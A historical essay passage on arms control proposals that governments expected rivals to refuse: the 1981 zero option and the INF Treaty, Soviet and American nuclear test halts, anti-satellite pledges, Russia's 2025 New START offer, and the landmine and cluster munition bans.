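Weinberger changed his mind, and on 13 October 1981 he told the National Security Council that a bold plan could capture world opinion. If the Soviet Union refused, he said, "they would take the blame for its rejection", and the Europeans would have no real alternative to accepting the missiles. He added that if it agreed, the United States would regain the balance it had lost. The historian Oliver Barton quotes the minutes in a chapter of Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021), *The INF Treaty of 1987*. They are unusually good evidence of a wish to shift blame, because Weinberger was speaking in private and before the refusal. They also suggest that he had considered a Soviet acceptance and found it tolerable.

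The allies had preferred a softer version called "zero plus", in which NATO would name elimination as its ultimate aim but also consider equal numbers above zero. British officials thought Washington would adopt it, and learned otherwise only on the day Reagan announced his choice. Some British officials did not want zero even if the Soviet Union accepted it. Michael Quinlan, a senior defence official, believed NATO needed missiles of this range, whether or not the SS-20 existed, to fill a gap between battlefield and intercontinental weapons. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, praised the offer in public but later wrote that she had gone along with it "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept".

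Reagan made the offer at the National Press Club in Washington on 18 November 1981, at an hour chosen for European audiences. He would cancel the Pershing IIs and cruise missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and two older types, the SS-4 and SS-5. In the excerpts in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Reagan's Zero Option* (2013), he counted 1,100 Soviet warheads on these missiles and no comparable American missiles. He was asking the Soviet Union to destroy weapons it had already deployed in exchange for an American promise not to deploy others. The Kremlin immediately rejected the offer as a "propaganda ploy".

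That evening Richard Burt, a State Department official, had a drink with Mary Kaldor, a British peace campaigner. He told her with a chuckle that the idea had come from her movement's banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20".

The presidential directive on the talks gave the American negotiators no fallback position. Peter Swiers, who worked on the issue at the State Department, said in an oral history interview published by ADST that their original instructions were to present the proposal and, if the Soviet side turned it down, say thank you, go home and start installing the missiles. Somebody then added a phrase telling the negotiators to listen to the Soviet side as well. Swiers thought this small addition proved very important because it kept the talks going.

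### Did the Americans want a refusal?

Thomas Graham, who served on the delegation for the US arms control agency, called the zero option "a formula for stalemate" and said its real purpose was to make the talks fail so that the deployments could go ahead. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA official, said he knew first-hand that some of its designers believed they had found a proposal that "would not get a yes". Wittner reported in Boston Review that other officials denied designing it to fail, although they all connected it with antinuclear feeling in Europe.

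In his oral history, Graham mistakenly placed Reagan's speech at Eureka College in Illinois, where Reagan spoke the following year. But his account of the motive agrees with MacEachin's and fits what Weinberger told the National Security Council.

MacEachin also spoke of only some of the designers, so Reagan may have meant the proposal sincerely. Fischer argues in *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative* that he did. Reagan thought nuclear weapons immoral, called for their elimination about 150 times by the end of his presidency, and saw the zero option as a first step. If she is right, Reagan sincerely made an offer that some of its drafters intended as a trick. His view mattered more than theirs because he would decide whether to honour the offer.

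The zero option soon stopped working as a way to make the Soviet Union take the blame. Barton writes that by mid-1982 European opinion had begun to turn against it, and opponents took its all-or-nothing terms as a sign that the Americans were not negotiating seriously. Haig had predicted this reaction.

That summer Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, tried a more moderate approach. During a walk in the woods near Geneva, he and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a compromise. The United States would give up the Pershing II but deploy cruise missiles, and the Soviet Union would keep an equal number of SS-20s. According to Graham, Reagan was at first open to the idea. Then Perle, who had been out of town, persuaded Weinberger to ask for a second meeting, and Reagan rejected the compromise. Kvitsinsky did not raise it again.

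In March 1983, as the allies pressed for progress, Reagan offered equal numbers above zero as an interim step and kept elimination only as a long-term aim. The Soviet Union rejected this too, and its delegation walked out of the talks when the first Pershing IIs reached West Germany that November. Barton judges that the zero option was by then "effectively dead".

### Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons

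The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev became Soviet leader. That spring Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had a small group of officers secretly draft a programme for eliminating all nuclear weapons. They held it back until Gorbachev had met Reagan in Geneva in November, when they thought it would have a better chance with both governments. Gorbachev sent it to Reagan on 14 January 1986 and announced it the next day without waiting for a reply. The National Security Archive (2016) summarises its three stages:

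1. Over five to eight years, the superpowers would halve their long-range nuclear weapons. They would also agree to remove all medium-range ones from Europe.
2. From 1990, Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals. All the nuclear powers would give up their short-range battlefield weapons and stop testing.
3. From 1995, they would destroy every nuclear weapon that remained, finishing by the year 2000.

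The plan also included a ban on weapons in space, which would have ended the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme.

Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, wrote that the drafters put the chance of American acceptance close to zero. They wanted propaganda points and a strong negotiating position. Like Weinberger, they had considered what would happen if the other side accepted. Akhromeyev reasoned that in a world without nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union could make full use of its advantage in conventional weapons.

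According to Grachev, Gorbachev saw the plan differently. He wanted to revive the stalled talks with a bold move, and he thought Reagan might respond because Reagan had spoken so often of a world without nuclear weapons. A diary from the time is better evidence for this than a biographer's later judgement. Three days after the announcement, Anatoly Chernyaev, who became one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, wrote that the leader seemed to have decided to end the arms race "at all costs", because the country could not recover under the burden of it. In his memoirs, Chernyaev called the plan mainly military propaganda. Both accounts may be right, since Gorbachev may have meant the plan seriously while the officers meant it as propaganda.

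Grachev also claimed that by adopting the officers' plan Gorbachev "trapped" his own military into supporting deep cuts. This seems to have worked only in part. In 1987 the generals tried to keep a new missile, the Oka, out of the treaty then under negotiation. Rather than attack disarmament itself, they argued that the Oka had a range of only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's minimum of 500, although a Soviet paper from that October put its real capability at up to 600. One would expect officials to resist in this way once their leader has publicly committed them to a goal.

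But Gorbachev could not rely on that commitment alone. He conceded the Oka to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, at a meeting that Akhromeyev joined only after the subject had changed. According to Akhromeyev, officers who kept complaining faced threats of Party discipline. Gorbachev was also lucky that in May 1987 a West German amateur pilot flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed in central Moscow. The flight gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace his defence minister and other commanders who opposed the treaty.

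### The American reply

American officials gave Reagan three options. The first, which Weinberger favoured, was to dismiss the plan as old propaganda and change nothing. The second was to welcome the goal in general terms but negotiate only on the first stage. The third, which Shultz recommended, was to answer with a detailed American plan that also met some Soviet concerns about missile defence.

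Perle did not even want the National Security Council to discuss the proposal. According to Shultz, Perle feared that Reagan would then order his officials to draw up a programme for abolition. The fear was reasonable, since Nitze recalled that when he and Shultz briefed Reagan on the letter, the president first asked why they should wait until 2000. Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". He added later that if the plan was a publicity stunt, the Soviets themselves would reveal it.

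At a meeting on 3 February everyone, including Shultz, agreed on the second option. Most of the allies were relieved that abolition now seemed less likely. Thatcher thought a world without nuclear weapons would favour the Soviet bloc. Only Helmut Kohl's government in West Germany supported both total elimination and the removal of medium-range missiles from Europe.

In his reply of 22 February, Reagan called Gorbachev's proposals "significant and positive". He endorsed abolition as a goal but tied it to conditions, such as a better balance of conventional forces, that put it far in the future. His only new offer was to eliminate intermediate-range missiles worldwide by the end of 1989. In practice, then, Gorbachev's plan led Washington to revive the zero option.

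The White House also told officials to treat the Soviet ideas as responses to American ones and to avoid calling them "Gorbachev proposals". This denied Gorbachev credit, though it may have made his ideas easier for Americans to accept.

Gorbachev thought Washington had dismissed his plan. In April he asked visiting members of Congress why, if the plan was propaganda, the United States did not "catch Gorbachev at his word". He did not know how seriously Reagan had taken it, because the five weeks of argument had been secret.

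### Reykjavik and the treaty

Gorbachev suggested a quick meeting, and the two leaders met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. He dropped the Soviet demand to count British and French missiles, which had blocked agreement for years. He also agreed that both sides would remove all their intermediate-range missiles from Europe and that each could keep 100 warheads elsewhere. In an interview with WGBH, Perle called this the first time the Soviet side had negotiated "more or less on the basis of zero option".

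In the final session Reagan suggested getting rid of all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied, "We can do it." They did not reach an agreement because Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan thought this would end the programme. Since Gorbachev had tied everything into a single package, the agreement on intermediate-range missiles was lost too. Perle believed the missile concessions had always been bait to make Reagan give up SDI.

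Gorbachev untied the package on 28 February 1987. Fischer explains that Soviet experts had concluded SDI was unlikely to work soon and that cheap countermeasures could overwhelm it. The National Security Archive (2019) describes a memorandum in which Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev added a political argument. Reagan had less than two years left in office and the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened him, so Yakovlev argued that Moscow needed a major initiative to get any agreement at all. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, and Yakovlev wanted better news for European audiences.

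The United States now had to decide whether it still wanted the deal it had proposed. Shultz recalled that backing out would have been "political dynamite". Weinberger wanted to keep some of the missiles and arm them with non-nuclear warheads, but Reagan overruled him. The two sides also extended the deal to shorter-range missiles and dropped the Reykjavik provision for keeping 100 warheads outside Europe. Perle remembered this last change as an American success. But at a Politburo meeting in April 1987, the Soviet foreign minister complained that the Americans wanted to keep the 100 warheads and opposed eliminating the missiles worldwide.

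Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and let each side inspect the other. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Together these made up only about 3 or 4 per cent of the existing nuclear arsenals.

The treaty lasted until 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew after several years of accusing Russia of developing a banned missile. It had never applied to China, which had become a greater concern for both countries.

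### Why the Soviet Union agreed in 1987

There are five competing explanations for the 1987 agreement. Comparing it with the Soviet refusal in 1981 and the walkout in 1983 helps to judge between them.

| | November 1981: refusal | November 1983: walkout | 1987: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| American offer of zero | New | Only a long-term aim | Revived |
| American missiles in Europe | None | First arrivals | In place |
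| West European protests | Very large | Very large | Past their height |
| Strain on the Soviet economy | Present | Present | Present |
| Soviet leader | Brezhnev | Andropov | Gorbachev |

The offer cannot explain the agreement by itself, since the Soviet Union had rejected the same idea in 1981. Reagan also shelved it for part of the six years that followed. It mattered more as a constraint on the Americans once Gorbachev was willing to accept it.

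Those who supported the deployments favour them as the explanation for the treaty. The Air & Space Forces Association says that after the missiles arrived "the Soviets folded". Gorbachev did fear the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet targets in about 15 minutes or less. Before Reykjavik he described it to colleagues as a gun pressed to the country's temple. The missiles also gave the United States something to trade, which it had lacked in 1981. But the deployments first led to the walkout, and the treaty came four years later. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had made the Soviet government less willing to compromise.

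Wittner gives the main credit to the peace movement. His case is strong for the American side, where fear of the protests helped produce the offer and later made it hard to withdraw. For the Soviet side, he can cite Gorbachev, who told the Politburo in February 1987 that untying the package would be a response to world public opinion. But the movement was strongest when the Soviet Union was refusing the offer. It may have encouraged the refusals, because Soviet leaders had little reason to make concessions to remove missiles that protesters might stop anyway. British officials believed at the time that the Soviet side would not negotiate seriously until it was sure the deployments would go ahead.

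Economic strain helps explain why Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race, as Chernyaev's diary suggests. It explains this treaty less well, since the treaty covered a small share of the weapons. Gorbachev's predecessors also faced economic strain but did not draw the same conclusion.

The change of leader fits the timing best. Gorbachev accepted terms that Brezhnev and Andropov had refused, agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans, and overrode his own generals to do it. But he also delayed the treaty by tying it to SDI. The other large change between 1981 and 1987 was the arrival of the American missiles, and a single case cannot fully separate the effects of the two. The Soviets walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived, before Gorbachev took power. Nobody knows what he would have offered without the missiles, though he would have had less to gain from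 the zero option.

### What a moderate offer would have lacked

Nitze's "walk in the woods" compromise is the best available comparison with the zero option, since it dealt with the same weapons in the same talks. The zero option had the advantage of being easier to verify, because under a complete ban a single missile would prove a violation. Swiers opposed Nitze's formula partly because inspectors would have had to count mobile missiles that either side could hide.

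Zero was also harder to abandon than a higher limit would have been, because anybody could understand a promise to remove all the cruise missiles, and few voters would have noticed a change from one limit to another. The Pentagon's hardliners had put the proposal forward, so they could not easily call it naive when the Soviet Union accepted it. Reagan was committed to it too and, unlike many of his officials, was glad to be.

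However, the moderate offer might have worked five years sooner. Graham thought it "would have settled the whole thing right then", on terms that favoured the United States. It would have kept the Pershing II out of Europe, and a later agreement could still have reduced the remaining missiles to zero. It is uncertain whether Moscow would have accepted it, given Kvitsinsky's silence on his return.

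The sweeping zero option probably produced a more thorough treaty than a moderate proposal would have, but only because a Soviet leader unlike his predecessors came to power in 1985, which nobody in Washington could have counted on in 1981. If Brezhnev's successors had all resembled him, the zero option would have given the United States its missiles and a propaganda point, and historians would have little reason to call it far-sighted.

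### The proposals that stayed refused

The INF Treaty is well known because it succeeded, so it is a poor guide to how often such proposals succeed. Suppose that governments make 200 sweeping proposals that they expect to fail, and 4 of them become treaties. Historians write about all 4, but about only 16 of the other 196. Someone who reads the histories will find 4 successes among 20 proposals and conclude that the chance of success is 20 per cent, when it is 2 per cent.

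The same negotiations included several other proposals that few people now remember. In February 1981 Brezhnev offered to stop deploying SS-20s if NATO gave up its plans. In December 1982 Yuri Andropov offered to keep only as many missiles in Europe as Britain and France had. Reagan's interim offer of 1983 failed, as did Gorbachev's 1987 suggestion that both sides also remove all battlefield nuclear weapons from Europe. Not all of these leaders expected to be refused, but with the zero option and the abolition plan there were six proposals, and one became a treaty.

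The abolition plan helped to restart the talks, but the part of it that reached the treaty was the part that most resembled the zero option. Counting the plan as a second success would therefore credit two proposals with one result. The plan's main demand, the end of all nuclear weapons by 2000, failed, as the Soviet disarmament plans of 1927 and 1959 had.

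## Does a call count for more when the caller restrains itself first?

Osgood and Kydd both expected a rival to take more notice of restraint than of words. The Soviet Union twice stopped its own nuclear tests and asked the United States to do the same, which allows a rough check of this idea. The United States eventually joined the halt in 1958 but refused in 1985, although the second Soviet halt lasted about three times as long as the first.

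### The test halt of 1958

Western officials had already considered calling for a halt that they did not expect to get. An Eisenhower Library chronology, put online by the human rights organisation ICAAD, records a suggestion passed on for Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, in 1954. The suggestion was that the West could propose a test moratorium to Moscow "without risk of acceptance and with propaganda advantage". Secretary of State Dulles decided against it.

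Alexander Akalovsky, who took part in the test ban talks for the United States, recalled in ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty LTBT* (2016) that in 1957 the Soviets kept pushing for a permanent ban on atmospheric tests although they "knew we wouldn't buy it".

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it had stopped testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. It reserved the right to start again if the Americans went ahead. Eisenhower (1958), in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, complained that Moscow had put its promise in "bold headlines" and the exception "in small type".

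The halt still influenced Eisenhower. The National Security Archive describes Washington as under great political pressure afterwards. He went ahead with the planned test series, Hardtack I, but had the laboratories add tests in case he announced a pause when it ended. He announced one in August, to start on 31 October.

Both sides used the interval to test as much as they could. The Soviet Union abandoned its own halt after about six months and carried out 17 tests in September and October, then two more in the first days of November. Eisenhower let those two pass. According to McDonnell, Eisenhower thought the rush had produced "more testing than thinking".

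The Defense Department expected a pause to put the United States at a military disadvantage, while James Killian, the president's science adviser, thought it would preserve the American lead. If Killian was right, the Soviet Union was proposing a pause while it was behind. McDonnell finds this puzzling, and it is some evidence that the Soviet call was more than a trick.

The moratorium began to fail almost at once but lasted nearly three years. Data from the last American tests suggested that seismographs could reliably detect underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons, four times the earlier estimate. The United States therefore wanted more inspections on Soviet soil, and Moscow refused. In February 1959, Douglas Dillon of the State Department said in a White House meeting that the Americans now mainly wanted to avoid blame when the talks failed.

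Fear of blame also kept the moratorium going. In April 1961 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union had probably not cheated, because being caught would be too embarrassing. After a hostile meeting with Khrushchev in Vienna that June, President Kennedy told congressional leaders that the question was how to break off the talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible". The Soviet Union resumed testing first, on 1 September, and the United States followed two weeks later with a hurried series that produced little useful data.

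### Kennedy's halt of June 1963

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. Eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests did not bring about the Moscow talks, although the treaty that soon followed makes it look like the best case for restraint. He announced in the same speech that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had already agreed to hold the talks. He also gave up little, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and went on testing underground.

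The terms of the Limited Test Ban Treaty mattered more than the caller's restraint. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Moscow feared inspectors would discover how far it had exaggerated its number of usable weapons. Countries can detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, so a treaty that left out underground tests did not need inspectors. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* also credits public demand for an end to radioactive fallout with forcing the negotiations.

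Two years earlier, Secretary of State Dean Rusk had suggested offering Moscow a very similar ban, on atmospheric and underwater tests. He expected the Soviets to refuse, and thought the refusal would put them in the wrong if they resumed testing. Like the zero option, this proposal was meant to put blame on the other side and later became a treaty with hardly any changes. Circumstances had changed in between, with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

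### The halt that Washington would not join, 1985–87

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed this as propaganda. That winter, Time magazine also called the freeze "rather self-serving."

Over the next year and a half, Gorbachev kept extending the halt on testing. In March 1986 he promised not to test until the next American test. The White House spokesman answered that nuclear weapons would remain an important part of the American deterrent, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't* reported. The Americans tested in April. Moscow declared itself free to test too but did not, and in August Gorbachev extended the halt to the end of the year.

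The American government gave two main reasons for staying out of the moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. It doubted that it could verify a ban, and it wanted some tests for the Strategic Defense Initiative, its missile defence programme. Gorbachev addressed the first objection in December 1985, when he wrote to Reagan that if both countries stopped testing, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating. Time reported that this made the administration start to listen, since Moscow had refused such visits for 25 years. Gorbachev could do nothing about the second objection, because exempting missile defence tests would have greatly weakened a ban.

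This halt was probably a real sacrifice. Moscow claimed as much, but the best evidence comes from FBIS (1986), the American government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, which had no reason to flatter Gorbachev. It concluded that his speech of August 1986 was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. But it also noticed that he was making unusual efforts to justify the halt to Soviet viewers, which suggested that people at home were puzzled and that he might be under pressure to resume.

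The critics did respond in August 1986, when the House of Representatives voted to stop paying for all but the smallest American tests for a year, provided that the Soviet Union did not test either. House leaders dropped the measure in October so that it would not limit Reagan's options at Reykjavik. One of the internal papers in Hoover Press' *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* begins with possible terms for a joint test moratorium, so Soviet officials were still working on the idea in private.

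On 8 December 1986, five senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister, proposed that the Soviet Union resume nuclear testing after the first American test of 1987 (Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues, 1986). The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, two days before Gorbachev separated the missile talks from his other demands.

### Two proposals about weapons in space

In February 2008 Russia and China presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would ban weapons stationed in space and the use of force against satellites. They revised it in 2014. The draft had no inspection system, and it let states keep building ground-launched missiles that could hit satellites, like the one China had used to destroy one of its own in January 2007. So the sponsors were offering to give up weapons they did not have in orbit while keeping the ones they had tested. The United States wanted to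 keep the option of basing missile defences in space, so few people can have expected it to agree.

Russia had also promised in 2004 not to be the first to place weapons in space. In December 2014 the UN General Assembly backed that promise and urged states to start work on the draft treaty. The vote was 126 to 4, with 46 abstentions, and the United States voted against. Russia and China had embarrassed the United States without restraining themselves. According to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, the United States opposed the draft without offering an alternative and was often on the defensive in UN votes.

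The United States changed its approach on 18 April 2022, when it pledged not to conduct destructive tests of "direct-ascent" anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up from the earth to hit their target. Five months earlier, Russia had used such a missile to destroy one of its own old satellites, creating at least 1,500 pieces of trackable debris, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

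Like the draft treaty, the pledge required little sacrifice. The United States had last shot down a satellite in 2008, with a missile built for another purpose, and had announced no plan for a dedicated anti-satellite weapon since the Cold War. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the wording still allowed tests against simulated targets. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, welcomed the pledge as confirming what had been implicit American policy for fourteen years (SatNews, *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing*, 2022). The United States also depends heavily on satellites, so it gains more than most countries from keeping debris out of orbit.

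Other countries soon followed, and by October 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, including every EU member, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023). A statement by space companies in June 2024 gave the same number. The General Assembly endorsed the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained.

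Only four countries have ever tested these weapons against satellites: the United States, Russia, China and India. So 36 of the 37 states that made the pledge promised not to do something they had never done. Austria noted in its pledge that it had never developed the capacity, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Three More Countries Join Pledge Against Destructive ASAT Tests*.

The American pledge won 29 more votes than the Russian promise had in 2014, and far fewer states abstained. Some of that difference may be due to restraint. But the two proposals also differed in substance, and a destroyed satellite is much easier to recognise than a weapon in orbit, since many satellites could serve as weapons. The timing also helped, because Russia had just scattered debris near the International Space Station and had invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

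In 2026, eighteen years after its first version, the treaty is still a draft, and the pledge is still voluntary. New Space Economy's *Global Counterspace Capabilities 2026 and the Shift Toward Everyday Space Conflict* (2026) summarises an assessment that lists the same four countries as having destroyed satellites. It adds that states using counterspace weapons in conflicts mostly choose jamming, hacking and other methods that do not create debris. States had reasons other than the pledge to prefer these methods, which are easier to deny and do not endanger their own satellites, though the pledge's supporters could claim some credit.

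### Russia's offer to keep the New START limits

The 2010 New START treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It was due to expire on 5 February 2026. On 22 September 2025, President Putin said Russia would keep to those limits for another year if the United States acted "in a similar spirit" (Liang 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*).

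This offer was conditional and required fairly little of Russia, which was already observing the limits. Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty, including the inspections, during the war in Ukraine, and Putin offered only to keep to the numerical limits. RUSI's *Beware Russia Bearing Arms Control Gifts* advised American officials to ask why he was making the offer now and what they would lose by rejecting it. A month later a Russian diplomat, Vorontsov (2025), presented the offer to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, so Washington was not its only audience.

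Refusal was not certain either. In October President Trump said that the proposal "sounds like a good idea to me". *Trump on New START* (Kimball, 2026) reports that by January his view was "if it expires, it expires". On the day the treaty ended, he wrote that American experts should work on a new and better treaty instead. He had long wanted China to take part, but China had long refused, saying that its arsenal was much smaller.

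The American government never formally answered Putin. According to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026), the two sides reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi, which the Kremlin confirmed and American officials did not. Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, complained that New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and said that the United States could draw on its reserve warheads. China's disarmament ambassador called the United States the "culprit" in the arms race and urged it to respond positively to Russia.

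In early February, Russia's foreign ministry said that the country no longer considered itself bound by the limits. But a week later the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to them for as long as the United States did, The Moscow Times (2026) reported. He thought the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them. If he was right, the United States had turned down the offer but was keeping to the limits anyway, at least for the moment.

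Russia gave up a possible advantage by keeping the limits. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators that if both countries abandoned the limits, Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could. But Russia would match any American increase, so the only risk it took by keeping the limits was that it might be slow to notice one.

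In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed Washington for the end of New START in an interview with the state news agency Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). Six months after the treaty expired, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By late September, the Kremlin said that talks should have started "yesterday".

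In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). More than a year after Putin's offer, Trump's refusal had drawn some criticism from arms control advocates, Democrats and China, but he did not seem anxious to please any of them.

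### Do states give up only what they no longer need?

Most of these cases fit the cynic's description.

| Proposal | What the caller gave up | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | About six months of tests, just after a series | Joined after finishing its own series |
| Kennedy's halt, 1963 | Atmospheric tests, after a series; underground tests went on | Signed a treaty, in talks already arranged |
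| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | All tests for almost 19 months | Kept testing |
| Draft space treaty, 2008 and 2014 | Nothing | Refused |
| American anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | A kind of test it had not made since 2008 | Russia and China voted against it |
| Russian offer on New START, 2025 | The chance to add warheads first | Gave no formal answer |

Halting tests just after a series is an obvious way to look generous without giving anything up, but it only works for a while. Suppose a laboratory spends three months of each year testing and the other nine studying the results and preparing the next series. If a halt begins just after a series, the laboratory loses no tests for nine months. After a year it has lost a whole series, and after two years it has lost two, while its rival may have tested throughout. By this measure, the Soviet halt of 1958 gave up almost nothing, while the halt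 of 1985 might have given up little at first but gave up more as it went on.

The halt that required the most sacrifice got the least from the other side, which fits poorly with the theory of costly signals. The two test halts that required little sacrifice came before a mutual moratorium and a treaty. One case cannot refute the theory, particularly since Reagan signed a different treaty with Gorbachev in 1987 and nobody can say how much the test halt had affected his opinion of Gorbachev. But the table does suggest that a rival gives more weight to what it would lose by joining than to what the caller has already lost. In August 1958 Eisenhower had just completed his tests, and his advisers disagreed about whether a pause would hurt at all. In 1985 Reagan's officials had tests they wanted to carry out.

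Restraint can be useful even when a country gives up only weapons it no longer needs, which also weakens the cynic's objection. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. He telephoned Gorbachev beforehand, and eight days later Gorbachev announced matching Soviet cuts, as the History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* recounts. The Warsaw Pact had already dissolved, so many of the American weapons no longer had the targets they were built for. Thousands of warheads still left service on both sides. Unneeded weapons can cause an accident or fall into the wrong hands, so having both sides give them up is worthwhile even if it reveals little about anyone's character.

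### Credible, or only harder to refuse?

If restraint made a call credible, the rival's officials should have begun to think better of the caller in private, but there is little sign of this in the American records. In his letter of April 1958, Eisenhower questioned what the Soviet halt really meant, and his advisers argued that summer about military advantage and world opinion. Hardly anybody claimed that Khrushchev had shown himself trustworthy. The analysts who watched Gorbachev in 1986 thought he was playing to Reagan's critics, even as they noticed the trouble he was taking at home.

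There is more evidence that a caller's restraint embarrasses the other side. Embarrassment helped push Eisenhower into a moratorium and kept both sides in it after they had stopped expecting a treaty. It also influenced the House of Representatives in 1986. The American pledge of 2022 left Russia and China voting with seven other states against a measure to keep debris out of orbit. A halt is hard to dismiss in public because the caller is visibly doing what it asks of others, and anyone who refuses has to explain why they cannot do the same.

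But the draft space treaty also embarrassed the United States in a UN vote, even though its sponsors had given up nothing. So a caller can embarrass a refuser without restraining itself first. Restraint probably adds to the embarrassment, because the refuser can no longer simply reply that the caller should go first. How much it adds depends on who is watching and whether the refuser cares what they think. Eisenhower worried about opinion abroad, while Trump in 2026 showed few signs of doing so.

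The best evidence for credibility is Gorbachev's letter of December 1985, which caught Washington's attention because it offered to admit inspectors. The offer was still only a promise, but a government that meant to cheat would have taken a serious risk in making it, because Reagan might have accepted. The Soviet Union had taken no such risk by halting nuclear tests for a few months, and the Reagan administration had given the halt little weight.

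## Do weapons bans change behaviour when the major powers refuse them?

A government that refuses to join a weapons ban may still talk about the weapon differently, for instance by calling it inhumane. It may go further and stop exporting, making or using it. Such a policy is hardest to keep when the government is fighting, or fears, a war in which the weapon would be useful.

Campaigners for the nuclear ban often point to earlier treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which went ahead without the major powers. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested both treaties by making these weapons valuable again in Europe.

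### Landmines and cluster munitions

Antipersonnel mines explode when somebody steps on or near them, sometimes decades after the soldiers who laid them have left. In 1996, talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, produced only limits on mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the CCW. They adopted one in September 1997, after rejecting American requests for an exemption in Korea and an easier way to withdraw during a war. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

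Norway led a similar effort against cluster munitions, bombs and shells that scatter many small bomblets. Some bomblets fail to explode and then act like mines. The 2008 treaty again went ahead without the United States, Russia and China.

The United States came close to complying with the landmine treaty for long periods without joining it, and it moved partway toward complying with the ban on cluster munitions.

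| American policy up to 2024 | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Use | None after the Gulf War of 1991, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002 | No large-scale use after the invasion of Iraq in 2003 |
| Production | None after 1997 | The last American manufacturer announced in 2016 that it would stop |
| Exports | Congress halted them in 1992 | Congress limited them in 2007 to types that rarely fail to explode |
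| Reversals | President Trump lifted limits on use in 2020, and President Biden restored them in 2022 | In 2017 the Pentagon dropped a promise to stop using older types after 2018 |
| Transfers to Ukraine | Approved in November 2024 | Began in July 2023 |

*Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), Adam Bower's study of the landmine ban and the International Criminal Court, argues that a treaty among willing states can create a standard by which people also judge the states outside it. An outsider then has to explain its conduct to its allies, and may change that conduct to avoid having to do so. The landmine treaty also affected alliances directly, because members could not help American forces lay mines. On this view, it matters that American presidents looked for alternatives to landmines instead of defending them as ordinary weapons.

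A sceptic can reply that the United States gave up little because it had little need for mines. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American forces mostly fought insurgents and moved around a great deal, so minefields would often have obstructed them. Congress had also halted mine exports five years before the treaty existed, although the campaign against mines was already under way.

The end of American cluster munition production is better evidence for Bower's argument. Textron, the manufacturer, blamed falling orders and a political climate that made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. A few months earlier, the US government had held up shipments to Saudi Arabia, whose coalition had used the weapons in Yemen. The stigma seems to have affected a company in a country that had refused the treaty, much as the campaigners hoped banks would affect the makers of nuclear weapons.

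### When the weapons became useful again

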